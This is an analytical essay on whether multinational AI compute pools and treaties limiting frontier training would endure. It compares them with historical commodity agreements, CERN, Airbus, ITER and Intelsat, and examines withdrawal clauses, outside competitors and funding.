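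Such a project would run against American interests, and Washington could undermine it by offering even one member large data center investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse such an offer. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join in the first place, because they need American security guarantees. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders, and he thinks the United States would try to buy them off too. Each departure would raise the cost for the remaining members. If ten countries split $500 billion equally, each owes $50 billion. If three leave, each of the other seven owes about $71 billion.

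The other danger is losing voters' support. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. Until then it would have little to show, while the alarm that led to its creation faded and the public grew more hostile to AI. He sets aside $80 billion, 16 percent of the budget, for measures such as electricity subsidies and payments to the regions that host data centers, and calls this "a package of bribes".

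A compute pool that Washington opposes would be worse placed than the tin agreement in one respect. Outside sellers profited from a commodity agreement while it lasted, because it held up their prices. In Leicht's scenario, the United States is the outsider, and it gains from breaking up the pool and can afford to pay for it. Belfield's allied project and Forethought's treaty both include the United States, which removes the outside pressure but leaves the project dependent on the member best able to proceed without the others.

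On this view, a shared need at signing is poor evidence that a compute pool will last. Within a few years, members will have different costs, fears and outside offers, and no authority can hold a member to a bargain it regrets. Leicht himself concludes that governments will not start such a project at all, but he also proposes remedies for defection, which would be pointless if no terms could make a difference.

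### A compute pool adds supply

An export quota gives its members a reason to oversell and benefits countries that stay outside. The argument against comparing joint training projects with commodity agreements is that these projects do neither.

At the costs that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, ten countries of 60 million people each would pay $11 a person for the leading training run. An eleventh country of the same size would lower that to $10, so the existing members have a reason to welcome newcomers, at least until the group becomes too large to manage. A new member of a quota agreement, by contrast, needs a share of a market that the others are already rationing.

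The members accept no limits at home, so they have none to break. The pool also does not raise the price of AI, so it gives outsiders no new opportunity to compete. A company in California may build a better model, but it would have tried even without the pool.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) makes the point in terms of public goods. A trained model is non-rival, meaning that one user's copy takes nothing from another's, and companies that adapt it create benefits that its developer cannot charge for. Private firms therefore invest less in models than would be best for society. The paper calls on governments to correct this shortage, whereas the tin council was trying to correct a glut.

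They too see a collective action problem, but one that arises before any agreement. Middle powers have the talent and money between them, but their national laboratories and favored companies compete with one another for markets, funding and prestige. They propose a joint company to train the basic models and a national firm in each country to adapt and run them. They compare these firms to national airlines, which own and fly the planes that Airbus sells.

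In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan think that such cooperation can do without "intricate treaties". Their example is Apertus, an open-source language model built in Switzerland. A group of laboratories and cloud providers pooled enough computing power to offer it free to users everywhere, and queries may run on machines in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia. Taylor and Tan estimate that if a joint laboratory trained the basic models, participating companies and universities could move up to 70 percent of their current spending on that stage to specialized models and uses. They advise governments to begin where each participant's own interest clearly outweighs the trouble of cooperating.

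On this view, diverging interests can even help. A single country that controls a frontier model can withhold it from others with little opposition at home. Abecassis and colleagues expect that some members of a partnership would object, which would make a general refusal to share the model harder to sustain. They also expect the data centers to stay useful if the project falls short.

Leicht rejects that last premise. He argues that a country needs its own model only if the United States might deny it the best ones, and in that case a model some months behind does not solve the problem. If access is safe, buying American models is cheaper. By that standard, a pool that misses the frontier has failed, even if it leaves buildings behind. The two sides disagree about the pool's purpose, which affects how long members would stay if it ran late. Members would also lose less by leaving if their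 assets kept their value outside the pool.

The comparison with public goods has limits too. Many countries can use copies of a model at once, but a chip that is answering questions for Canadian users cannot serve German ones at the same moment. Members can also fight over which of them hosts the data centers and gets the jobs. If the laboratory publishes its models for anyone to use, as Taylor and Tan propose, a country can have them without paying, so each government has a reason to let the others fund the work. Restricting the license to members would solve this, but the models would no longer be open to everyone.

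Tan and colleagues, who propose an Airbus for AI, concede that politics could spoil the project. They expect governments to favor their own companies and warn that public support may waver from one budget to the next. They would start with four laboratories rather than twenty, avoid permanent national quotas for contributions, and plan an orderly shutdown in case the company does not deliver. Their suggested prototype needs ten people for three months and about $150,000 of computing. Little money would be lost if it failed, but its success would be little evidence that governments could share a bill of several billion dollars.

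The argument's largest gap is that it covers only capacity-sharing schemes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training, with verification central because the parties do not trust one another. (This is David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Adrien Abecassis who co-wrote the middle-power memo.) Forethought likewise wants its project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. Such a monopoly loses its value if outsiders keep developing AGI, much as a tin quota did when outsiders kept producing tin.

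### The terms decide

Gilbert rejects the strongest conclusion of the case for pessimism, though his work supplies much of that case. In his 2011 chapter for Prakash, he calls it incorrect "both as a matter of logic and history" to say that price stabilization must break down. He argues that only the tin agreement collapsed, after working for 25 years. In the others, intervention lapsed because governments lost the will to continue or decided that the benefits had become too small or the costs too large. If he is right, better terms might have persuaded members to continue.

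Three kinds of clause matter most here. A duration clause sets the date on which an agreement ends unless its members renew it. An escape clause lets a member suspend an obligation for a time, say during a financial crisis, without leaving. A withdrawal clause lets a member leave permanently after giving notice. All three weaken a promise on paper, but a government that cannot foresee its situation in ten years may refuse to sign without them. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos and her coauthor Allison Nau treat the right to withdraw as an incentive to join.

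In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke applies this literature to an AI treaty. He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model, and that some weaker countries stay out. He surveys eight arms control and environmental regimes and finds that their terms for leaving vary widely.

| Treaty | How long it runs | How a member can leave |
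|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | Two years' notice, no reason needed; the treaty then ends for everyone |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| START, on US and Soviet nuclear arms (1991) | 15 years, with a possible five-year extension | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, once the treaty has been in force for three years |
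| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, citing extraordinary events; not during an armed conflict |

None of the eight sets conditions under which the members would declare the treaty's work complete and end it. They mainly cover early withdrawal by individual states. The commodity schemes that closed in good order had a clear end point, such as the sale of the last surplus tin, but an AI treaty would not have an obvious one. Finke would give the members five years to agree on one. A new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

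During those years a member could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke bases the period on the threat from a hypothetical country outside the treaty that has enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data center. The fastest such center so far took about four months to build, so members could resume training before the outsider caught up. Without a plausible outsider, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. About 28 percent of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, 86 in all, have notice periods of four months or less.

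He also expects a lawful way out to reduce cheating, since a government that feels trapped is more likely to break the rules in secret. That matters because he assumes members could not switch off one another's data centers and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

For a capacity-sharing scheme, Leicht would instead make it harder to leave. Members would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they could not recover if they defected, and he would restrict how early they could withdraw their equity. Both he and Finke could be right about their own cases. A country that leaves a joint laboratory takes money the other members were counting on, so they want its contribution locked in, whereas a country asked to stop training large models gives up something it may need for its defense and may not sign unless it can withdraw. A lock-in strong enough to prevent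 withdrawal may also deter countries from joining.

Forethought worries most that the strongest member, the United States, might wait until the project had built AGI and then seize the data centers. The kill switches and the divided model described in the previous section are meant to prevent this. Members would also have the right to buy chips of H100 class or better, so a founder that left might lose its supply. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents the satellite organization as proof that a multilateral project of this sort can work.

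The Forethought draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally cannot leave a treaty that has no provision for ending or leaving it, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The draft says that new arrangements will replace it by a certain date, so lawyers could dispute whether this rule applies. A founder that wanted to leave before that date might have no clear legal right to do so.

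The rubber agreement gives one reason to doubt that terms matter as much as this view requires. It adjusted its price band by a formula linked to past prices, which was a sensible way to keep targets from becoming outdated and reduced the risk of insolvency. But as the band followed the market, producing governments saw less and less use in the scheme, and they still fought over every cut in the floor price. Gilbert reports that members left partly because they felt the agreement did too little to stabilize prices.

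The other problem is evidence. Countries with similar interests find it easier to agree on good terms, and they would probably have stayed together longer anyway. A long-lived treaty with a well-designed withdrawal clause therefore does not show that the clause made it last. Separating the effect of the rules from that of shared interests would require comparing schemes with similar members and different rules, and the record has few of those.

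### Five questions on which the views part

The three views give different answers to five questions.

1. *Do joint projects have a better record than commodity agreements?* If the comparison with tin and coffee is wrong, governments that built something together, such as Airbus or CERN, should have stayed together far more often than governments that restricted exports. Those who think sovereign pools break up would expect quarrels over money and withdrawals there too. Those who put the terms first would expect the joint projects to differ among themselves according to their rules.

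2. *Would outsiders undo the pool?* A pool that only adds computing power does not help outsiders as a managed price did, but it may still fall so far behind them that its members lose interest. A limit on training is closer to the commodity case, because it gives outsiders time to catch up.

3. *Would members cheat?* In a capacity-sharing scheme, cheating would mean promising money or chips and delivering late, or not at all. Whether inspectors could detect illegal training more easily than governments detected smuggled coffee matters most for proposals like those of Forethought and Scher.

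4. *Would the exit of one member break the pool?* This depends on how replaceable the member is, what it can take with it and who might pay it to go. Leicht expects Washington to make offers. He would answer with locked-in contributions, whereas Finke would allow a short and lawful way out.

5. *Would debt break it?* Here the nature of the product may offer little protection. A scheme that adds to supply can borrow against assets that lose value just as easily as one that holds supply back, and AI chips age faster than tin. What counts is whether the pool itself may borrow, and whether its members have promised in advance to cover its losses.

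## Do joint projects have a better record?

People who reject the comparison with tin and coffee can cite other precedents. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article to the middle-power memo, names CERN, Airbus, and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France. Forethought adds Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. All four lost members and carried on without them. Their costs and delays are less encouraging, and Intelsat's history also includes a failed restriction agreement.

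### CERN, Airbus and ITER

Twelve European governments set up CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each. Yugoslavia left in 1961 because it could not afford the fee. Spain joined that year, left in 1969, also to save money, and returned in 1983. Britain refused in 1968 to help pay for a much larger accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron, but changed its mind about two years later. CERN had built the machine by the time Spain returned.

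CERN budgeted 2.6 billion Swiss francs for its Large Hadron Collider, and a 2001 review found that the machine would cost about 480 million more. The collider started in 2008, three years late. CERN covered the gap by cutting other research and borrowing, and no member left because of the overrun. By 2025 CERN had 25 members.

Airbus began in 1967, when Britain, France and West Germany agreed to develop an airliner, the A300. Britain and France were to pay 37.5 percent each and West Germany 25 percent. Britain withdrew in 1969, doubting that the aircraft would sell, and the other two split the project equally. But Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, stayed on as a subcontractor, using its own money and a West German loan. Britain came back in 1979, when its state-owned manufacturer, British Aerospace, bought 20 percent of Airbus. The company's successor sold that stake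 in 2006, and factories in Wales still make the wings.

The worst overrun came later, on the A380, a double-deck airliner launched in 2000. It was almost two years late and billions of euros over budget, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021 after building about 250. The loss did not threaten the partnership, because Airbus had by then become a single company with several profitable models. It delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025.

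ITER grew out of talks between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community designed the reactor together, but Congress objected to the cost and the United States left in 1999. The remaining partners redesigned ITER to cost about half as much. The United States returned in 2003, and China, South Korea and India also joined. Under the 2006 treaty, the EU covers five elevenths of the construction cost and the six other members cover one eleventh each, mostly by manufacturing parts at home.

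Under that treaty, no member could withdraw in the first ten years, the host can never withdraw, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs. Payments were less reliable than membership, since Congress cut nearly all of the American contribution for 2008. Britain, which took part through the EU, dropped out after Brexit and decided in 2023 not to rejoin.

ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion on the fusion reactor and to start it in 2016. By 2024 the start had slipped to 2034 and the cost was probably above €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact total, because each member pays for its own parts and accounts for them in its own way.

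### The bargain behind Intelsat

Intelsat matters most here, because Forethought modeled its draft AI treaty on it. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and had the only Western rockets that could launch them. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology and decided to get the best terms they could. The United States wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries in the Cold War, and a purely American network would have appealed to them less.

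In August 1964, governments signed an interim treaty to set up a global communications satellite system. The treaty, published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and the Vatican 0.05. Of the estimated $200 million cost, the American share was $122 million and the Vatican's was $100,000. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

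The United States could carry ordinary decisions with its own 61 votes. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes on top of those of the largest member. Britain and France together could supply them. If the members could not agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 votes, the combined quota of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay these urgent decisions but not block them permanently.

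New members could together hold no more than 17 percent, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion to make room. The American share could thus fall only to 50.6 percent. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 percent, but the treaty's annex has 61.0, and only the higher figure keeps the minimum above half.)

A member could leave on three months' notice, but it still had to pay what it already owed and a share of the future costs of contracts signed before it gave notice. The other members took over its quota. If Britain had left, the American share would have risen from 61 to 66.6 percent. No member had to pay for costs above the original $200 million. If one declined, the others could pay its part and receive larger quotas in return.

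Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The Europeans had accepted American control in exchange for a promise to negotiate a permanent treaty within a few years, by which time they expected to be in a stronger position.

### How the American share fell

The permanent treaty, opened for signature in 1971 and in force from 1973, changed how members acquired votes. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), each member's investment share followed its share of the network's use. A country that made more calls by satellite paid more, owned more and had more votes on the board. No board member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, regardless of use.

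A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however many votes they held. So even a member with 40 percent of the votes could not pass a decision alone, or block one alone if nearly everyone else supported it. In Forethought's draft for AI, by contrast, the United States would have a fixed 52 percent and could block any decision.

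Because investment followed use, the American share fell without a new negotiation each time. It was 23 percent by 1985 (Cowhey and Aronson, *The Great Satellite Shootout*, 1985) and about 22 percent in 1999. Commodity agreements mostly had to renegotiate their quotas.

Few members left Intelsat. The Republic of China, on Taiwan, withdrew in December 1976, and the People's Republic joined in August 1977. The communist government of reunified Vietnam announced that it would keep the membership it had inherited. By the mid-1990s Intelsat had 148 members and 25 satellites that served almost every populated place on earth, according to *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin 2005).

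### The limits on rival satellites

Most of this involved sharing capacity, but the members had also agreed to restrain competition with the shared network, and that agreement turned out differently.

The interim treaty committed its members to a "single global" commercial system. The 1971 treaty kept the phrase but conditionally allowed separate systems. A member that wanted its own satellites for international telephone or television traffic first had to consult the others to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The members' findings were only recommendations, and the treaty exempted satellites used solely for national security.

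Intelsat needed this protection because it charged every country the same rate for the same service, so busy routes subsidized quiet ones. Suppose nine circuits across the Atlantic cost $10,000 a year each to provide, and one circuit to a Pacific island costs $50,000. The uniform rate is $14,000. The Atlantic users could save $4,000 a circuit by launching a satellite of their own, and if they all did, the island's rate would rise to $50,000. Intelsat therefore did have a price to defend, and its biggest members could most easily undercut it.

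The limits worked while the United States enforced them and nobody else could launch satellites. When France and West Germany built a satellite called Symphonie, the United States agreed to put it into orbit in 1974 only if they did not use it commercially. This made France more determined to have a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. That year Intelsat approved Eutelsat, a regional European network. The European telephone authorities had argued that the network would do no harm because they would not use satellites at all without a system of their own. Cowhey and Aronson report that Intelsat's board had approved five regional systems by 1985, although it persuaded Indonesia not to pursue a regional news service.

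The United States, Intelsat's founder, made the decisive breach. In 1983 a small American company, Orion, applied to launch a transatlantic satellite for large corporations. Intelsat's members voted unanimously against the idea that October. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were in the national interest. Two months later, all 109 members except the United States supported an Intelsat resolution against them. The American regulator went ahead anyway, and Intelsat did not start the formal procedure for finding economic harm. Katkin doubts that it could have enforced a finding against a member that refused to comply.

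The first private American satellite for international traffic was launched in 1988, the same year the first fiber-optic cable across an ocean entered service. By 1996, cables carried three times as many international telephone calls to and from the United States as satellites did, excluding calls to and from Canada and Mexico. By 1999, Intelsat owned 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit.

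### Intelsat's end as a public body

Competition made Intelsat, a treaty organization, look slow. In 1999 its own board listed its handicaps, including rigid prices, cautious decisions because the owners had unlimited liability, and discussions that competitors could follow. The board also listed the rule tying each member's investment to its use, which had earlier let the American share fall without a quarrel. Once members could buy capacity elsewhere, they had less reason to invest in proportion to what they used.

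The members voted that year to turn Intelsat into a company. The U.S. Congress' *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), known as ORBIT, then set many of the terms. If Intelsat missed the law's deadlines, it would lose most of its American business. It transferred its assets on July 18, 2001, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Private investors bought the company for $5 billion in 2005. It later went through bankruptcy, and SES, a satellite operator in Luxembourg, agreed to pay $3.1 billion for it and completed the purchase in July 2025 (SES, 2025). A small treaty organization still exists to make sure that poor and remote countries keep their connections.

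Intelsat's time as a public body ended much better than the tin council did. Its members received shares in a working business, and the service continued without a break. For almost three decades under the permanent treaty, Intelsat had done what its members set it up to do.

But Intelsat supports only half of the bargain that Forethought proposes. It shows that governments can finance and run a strategic technology together under weighted votes, but it is poor evidence that members will refrain from building their own, since the largest member stopped holding back once its companies saw a market. Intelsat did keep a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic for over a decade, which could be long enough for an AGI project that might need only a few years. But the monopoly lasted because nobody else in the West could launch a satellite, whereas China and several companies inside the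 proposed membership already train strong AI models.

### Why these projects survived departures

When a country leaves a joint project, the remaining members lose its future contributions. When Spain left CERN, for example, the others lost its fee but still had the accelerators in Geneva. A country that leaves an export quota also becomes a competitor, and its extra output lowers the price the remaining members receive.

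The second reason these projects survived is that members can share the result without using it up, as with a trained AI model. CERN fits well because it publishes its results, which Spanish physicists could read whether or not Spain paid. ITER's members are all entitled to the knowledge the project generates. The argument works less well for Airbus and Intelsat. Two airlines cannot fly the same Airbus at once, and the partners instead shared the cost of designing it. Satellite circuits are limited too, but Intelsat used only about half of its capacity between 1981 and 1983, so an additional user took almost nothing away from the others.

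The third reason, that joint projects have no price to defend, holds for CERN and ITER. Airbus sells at whatever price it can get in competition with Boeing. Intelsat did have a price to defend, and its defense failed much as those of the commodity agreements did.

Each project also had members willing to keep paying. France and West Germany wanted the A300 enough to take on Britain's share between them after it withdrew, and the EU, as host, pays almost half of ITER's cost. None of the four projects has permanently lost its main backer. The closest case is the United States and Intelsat, where the other members chose to privatize.

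### How well AI fits the pattern

CERN's shared facilities last for decades. An accelerator from 1959 still feeds the Large Hadron Collider, which runs in a tunnel dug in the 1980s for an earlier machine. In an AI data center, the building and the power connection last, but the chips fall behind within a few years, which also makes them poor security for a loan. A country that rejoined a compute pool after 14 years away, as Spain did at CERN, would find none of the original chips in use, and the members who had stayed would have paid for several generations of replacements.

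Intelsat is a closer match because it also had to keep replacing outdated equipment. Its first satellite had 240 circuits and its fifth generation had 12,000. It could keep upgrading because its members were telephone companies and ministries that needed the capacity and earned money from every call. A compute pool would have a similar income only if its members' companies and agencies used its models, which they would do only if the models were good enough to choose over American ones.

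Delay would therefore do more harm to an AI project than to ITER, whose members have stayed through an 18-year slip partly because nobody else has a working fusion power plant. The middle-power memo assumes that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, an AI project that planned to match the leaders and finished two years late on its original budget would have spent about a sixth as much as they were then spending. Belfield thinks that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did. The companion article counters that spending is not all that matters, since the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading models while spending less. That helps a project with a slightly smaller budget more than one that is late, because the late project's rivals can adopt the same cost-saving methods.

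Commercial rivalry is another difference. CERN's members do not compete to sell particle physics, and Intelsat's members were mostly national monopolies serving separate countries. Airbus did bring rivals together, but the partners eventually gave up building their own large airliners, a bigger concession than any AI capacity-sharing proposal would require. Taylor and Tan's plan for AI companies to share a basic model could work if that model is the expensive part and the profits come from later stages. A company that believes its basic model is its main advantage would have little reason to join.

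AI's military value is the hardest difference to design around. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available. The Intelsat treaty exempted national security satellites, so the armed forces built their own networks while the commercial project went ahead. Forethought notes that American arms export rules still made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate, since the same model that writes software for a bank may find weaknesses in an enemy's network. If an AI treaty copied Intelsat's exemption, a government could train whatever it wanted by calling it defense, but without the exemption, members would have to put part of their military power under a shared board.

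Forethought acknowledges the difficulty and suggests limiting full access to a few close allies. It also sees more reason for cooperation on AI than on satellites, because the United States could have built the satellite network alone, but its AI companies depend on chip makers and suppliers abroad. American allies would therefore have more to bargain with than the Europeans had in 1964 and could hold out for better terms than Intelsat's, although that might slow the negotiations.

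### The projects that nobody cites

People choose CERN and Airbus as examples because they succeeded, while Europe's first joint rocket has been mostly forgotten. In the 1960s seven countries founded the European Launcher Development Organisation to avoid depending on American rockets. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, with no strong central management to make the parts work together. Britain began to pull out in the late 1960s. The complete rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and the members abandoned it in 1973.

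Its aim, independence from an American monopoly, is close to that of the middle-power AI partnership. Largely the same countries then tried again under different rules, which is rare. France paid for more than 60 percent of Ariane, its space agency ran the project, and the new rocket worked. This is some support for the view that a joint project's terms decide whether it succeeds. But the rules were not the only change, because the dispute over Symphonie had also made France want a rocket more than before.

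A joint project can also last too long. Britain and France signed a treaty in 1962 to build the supersonic airliner Concorde, with no clause for withdrawal. A new British government wanted to cancel the aircraft in 1964 but stayed in, partly because its lawyers warned that France could sue. The two countries stayed in and kept their promises better than the members of any commodity agreement with quotas, but Concorde failed as a business, and only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service.

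Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of International Organizations*, examined more than 500 bodies that governments had founded since 1815 and found that over a third no longer existed. That rate is far lower than the one for commodity agreements, but the two measure different things. The coffee organization, for instance, would count as a survivor here even though it no longer controls exports.

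Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to correct for this by checking whether international economic organizations were still doing their work. About half were, a tenth were dead, and nearly four in ten were what she calls zombies, still operating but making little progress toward their goals. Neither study separates joint construction projects from other bodies, so neither gives a failure rate for schemes like CERN. A capacity-sharing compute pool could plausibly become a zombie. Its members would have little reason to leave, and they might keep meeting and renewing a modest budget for years after the pool's models had stopped being worth using.

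## Would outsiders undo the pool?

Whether a pool's models stay worth using depends largely on what countries and companies outside the pool do. Outsiders also caused the oldest kind of failure among commodity agreements, in which members raised prices by holding back supply and the higher prices paid for new mines and plantations elsewhere. Buyers respond to higher prices too. According to the World Bank, when tea growers in India, Ceylon and the Dutch East Indies cut production between 1929 and 1933, the price of cheap tea rose and drinkers switched to better teas.

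The response can be large, as it was with oil. OPEC quadrupled its price in 1973–74. The World Bank reports that output from Alaska, the North Sea and the Gulf of Mexico then grew from 2.2 percent of the world total in 1975 to 14 percent in 1985, taking market share from OPEC, and that world demand fell by 10 percent between 1979 and 1983. New producers don't always leave when the price falls. From 2014, OPEC let prices drop to try to push out American shale oil, but the shale companies cut their costs and kept growing.

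### Coffee, rubber and sugar between the wars

Brazil grew more than 85 percent of the world's coffee when it began to restrict supply in 1905. It banned new planting, and banks bought coffee and stored it until the price rose. The banks made money, but the higher price encouraged farmers elsewhere to plant, and Brazil abandoned the programs. After the crash of 1929 it tried again, this time destroying part of its crop. It stopped in 1937, and by 1940 its share of world production had fallen to 55 percent.

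The controls may have been worthwhile despite that loss. A country that sells less at a higher price for thirty years may earn more than one that defends its market share, and other countries would have planted some coffee anyway. But by the 1930s, Brazil was paying to burn coffee while its competitors sold theirs.

In 1922 British interests controlled about 75 percent of rubber production, mostly in Malaya and Ceylon, and the United States bought about 75 percent of the crop. A committee chaired by James Stevenson drew up a plan that gave each estate a standard output and let it export a percentage of that amount. The colonial governments adjusted the percentage to keep the London price near 1 shilling 3 pence a pound and taxed exports above the limit at prohibitive rates. The Dutch refused to join, but *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* notes that British estates in the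 Dutch East Indies, which produced 25 to 30 percent of the colony's rubber, restricted their exports voluntarily.

By the end of 1924, estates could export only half their standard output. Then tire makers introduced a low-pressure tire that needed about two pounds more rubber. The New York price rose from 34 cents a pound in January 1925 to $1.23 in July, according to Wueschner's *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926*. The United States, Britain's largest customer, was paying to develop competing supplies. Hoover, then the commerce secretary, had already asked Congress for $500,000 to find places where American companies could grow rubber, and he backed research on synthetic rubber. The tire maker Firestone obtained land for a plantation in Liberia in 1926.

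Smallholders in the Dutch East Indies also planted heavily from 1925 to 1927. A rubber tree takes six or seven years to yield, so most of that rubber reached the market after Britain had lifted the restriction in November 1928. Until the new trees matured, outsiders could raise output only by tapping their existing trees harder. The average New York price fell from about 73 cents in 1925 to 22 cents in 1928, only 5 cents more than in 1922.

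In July 1925 the colonial secretary, Leopold Amery, told Parliament that he understood Dutch rubber output had grown, especially from native growers (Hansard, 1925). Two years later he conceded that steady prices "must obviously benefit all producers who are not subject to restriction", but he saw no long-run harm to British interests (Hansard, *Rubber Output Restriction*).

He was probably wrong. *About Rubber* reports that Malaya exported more rubber in 1919 than the rest of the world combined. *The Evolving Political Economy of Malaya's Rubber Development* reports that by 1941 the Dutch East Indies produced more than Malaya did. Malaya also restricted planting in the 1930s, so this change can't be attributed to the Stevenson plan alone.

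Sugar producers from seven exporting countries (Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Belgium, Hungary, Java and Cuba, according to Time) signed an agreement in Brussels in May 1931. Peru and Yugoslavia also took part. The members' share of world sugar production fell from nearly 50 percent that year to 25 percent by 1933/34. They cut their output by about 7.2 million tons, but producers elsewhere added 5.2 million, replacing almost three-quarters of the cut. The agreement collapsed in 1935, a year before it was due to end.

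High prices can't explain the growth of outside sugar producers, because the world price stayed well below the 2 cents a pound at which members of the agreement could have raised their quotas. Most of the new producers grew behind tariffs. The United States raised its duty on Cuban sugar in 1930 and let in sugar from its own territories duty-free. Cuba's share of American consumption fell from 52 percent in 1929 to 25 percent in 1933, while the Philippines' share rose from 10 to 20 percent. India protected its own growers, and Japan expanded production in Taiwan until it hardly needed imports. Sugar is a closer parallel to AI than coffee is, because governments that want their own supply may build it whatever the market price.

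### When cutting output stops paying

Two numbers describe these responses. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of outsiders' supply, e_o, is the percentage by which their output rises. If the members supply a share s of the world market, the elasticity of demand that they face as a group is

(e_d + (1 − s) × e_o) / s

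Members can sell only what buyers want and outsiders don't supply. If members supply 65 tonnes of a 100-tonne market (the average share in the postwar agreements) and e_d is 0.3, a 10 percent price rise reduces purchases to 97 tonnes. With e_o at 0.2, outsiders increase their sales from 35 tonnes to 35.7, which leaves 61.3 for the members. Members then sell 5.7 percent less but earn 10 percent more per tonne, so the elasticity they face is 0.57 and their revenue rises by almost 4 percent.

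With e_o at 1.0, outsiders sell 38.5 tonnes and the members sell 58.5, 10 percent less than before. The elasticity is now 1.0, so cutting output no longer raises revenue. The members' profits might still rise a little, because they save the cost of producing 6.5 tonnes, but they have idle mines and unemployed miners.

Outsiders' supply can respond little to a high price at first and much more later. Dutch smallholders could add little supply in response to a high price in 1925 but a great deal by 1932. Members' revenue may therefore rise for years before it falls, leading them to overestimate how long the scheme can last.

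The table keeps e_d at 0.3 throughout. The elasticities are illustrative, and only the shares come from the record.

| Members' share of supply | Example | Elasticity they face if e_o = 0.2 | Elasticity they face if e_o = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Brazil's coffee, 1905 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 65% | Average postwar agreement | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 55% | Brazil's coffee, 1940 | 0.71 | 1.36 |
| 50% | Sugar agreement, 1931 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
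| 25% | Sugar agreement, 1933/34 | 1.80 | 4.20 |

When outsiders grew only 15 percent of the world's coffee, even a large increase in their output did Brazil little damage. But each year of high prices lowered Brazil's share, which made the next restriction less rewarding. If the price elasticity of demand (e_d) is 0.3, a group with less than 30 percent of supply loses revenue by cutting output, even if outsiders don't increase theirs.

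If the Carnegie Endowment's coalition tried to manage the price of computing with 5 percent of world supply, it would have to withdraw 6 percent of its capacity to raise the price by 1 percent.

### A shared model and a moving frontier

Outsiders cannot undercut a capacity-sharing pool because it has no price to defend, but they keep improving the alternatives to its AI model. They have far more money to spend on this than any pool does. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put worldwide spending on data centers in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, and Leicht's middle-power project would spend about an eighth of that a year. Planned one-gigawatt sites in Australia and France would at best match what the industry's leaders had built years earlier.

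How much this matters depends on the distance between the best models and the cheap ones. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls this distance the "frontier premium" and argues that a middle power's strategy should depend on it and on the speed of progress. If the premium is small, members of a pool can use free models and would gain little from a shared one. If the premium is large and progress is fast, a shared model would be most valuable, but the pool would have the most trouble keeping up. The pool's best chance is a large premium with slow progress, because a shared model would be valuable and the pool would have time to catch up.

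The cheap alternatives are mostly open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The best come mainly from Chinese laboratories and trail the leading American models by months. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months.

The gap between free models and the frontier sets a minimum budget for the pool. Suppose that spending on the leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year, as the middle-power memo assumes, and that a developer's distance from the frontier depends only on what it spends. To beat free models that are a year behind, a pool has to spend at least 42 percent of what the leaders spend. That share rises to 65 percent if free models are six months behind and 80 percent if they are three months behind. The memo projects that the leading run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028,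 so the pool would need about $2.8 billion, $4.3 billion or $5.3 billion.

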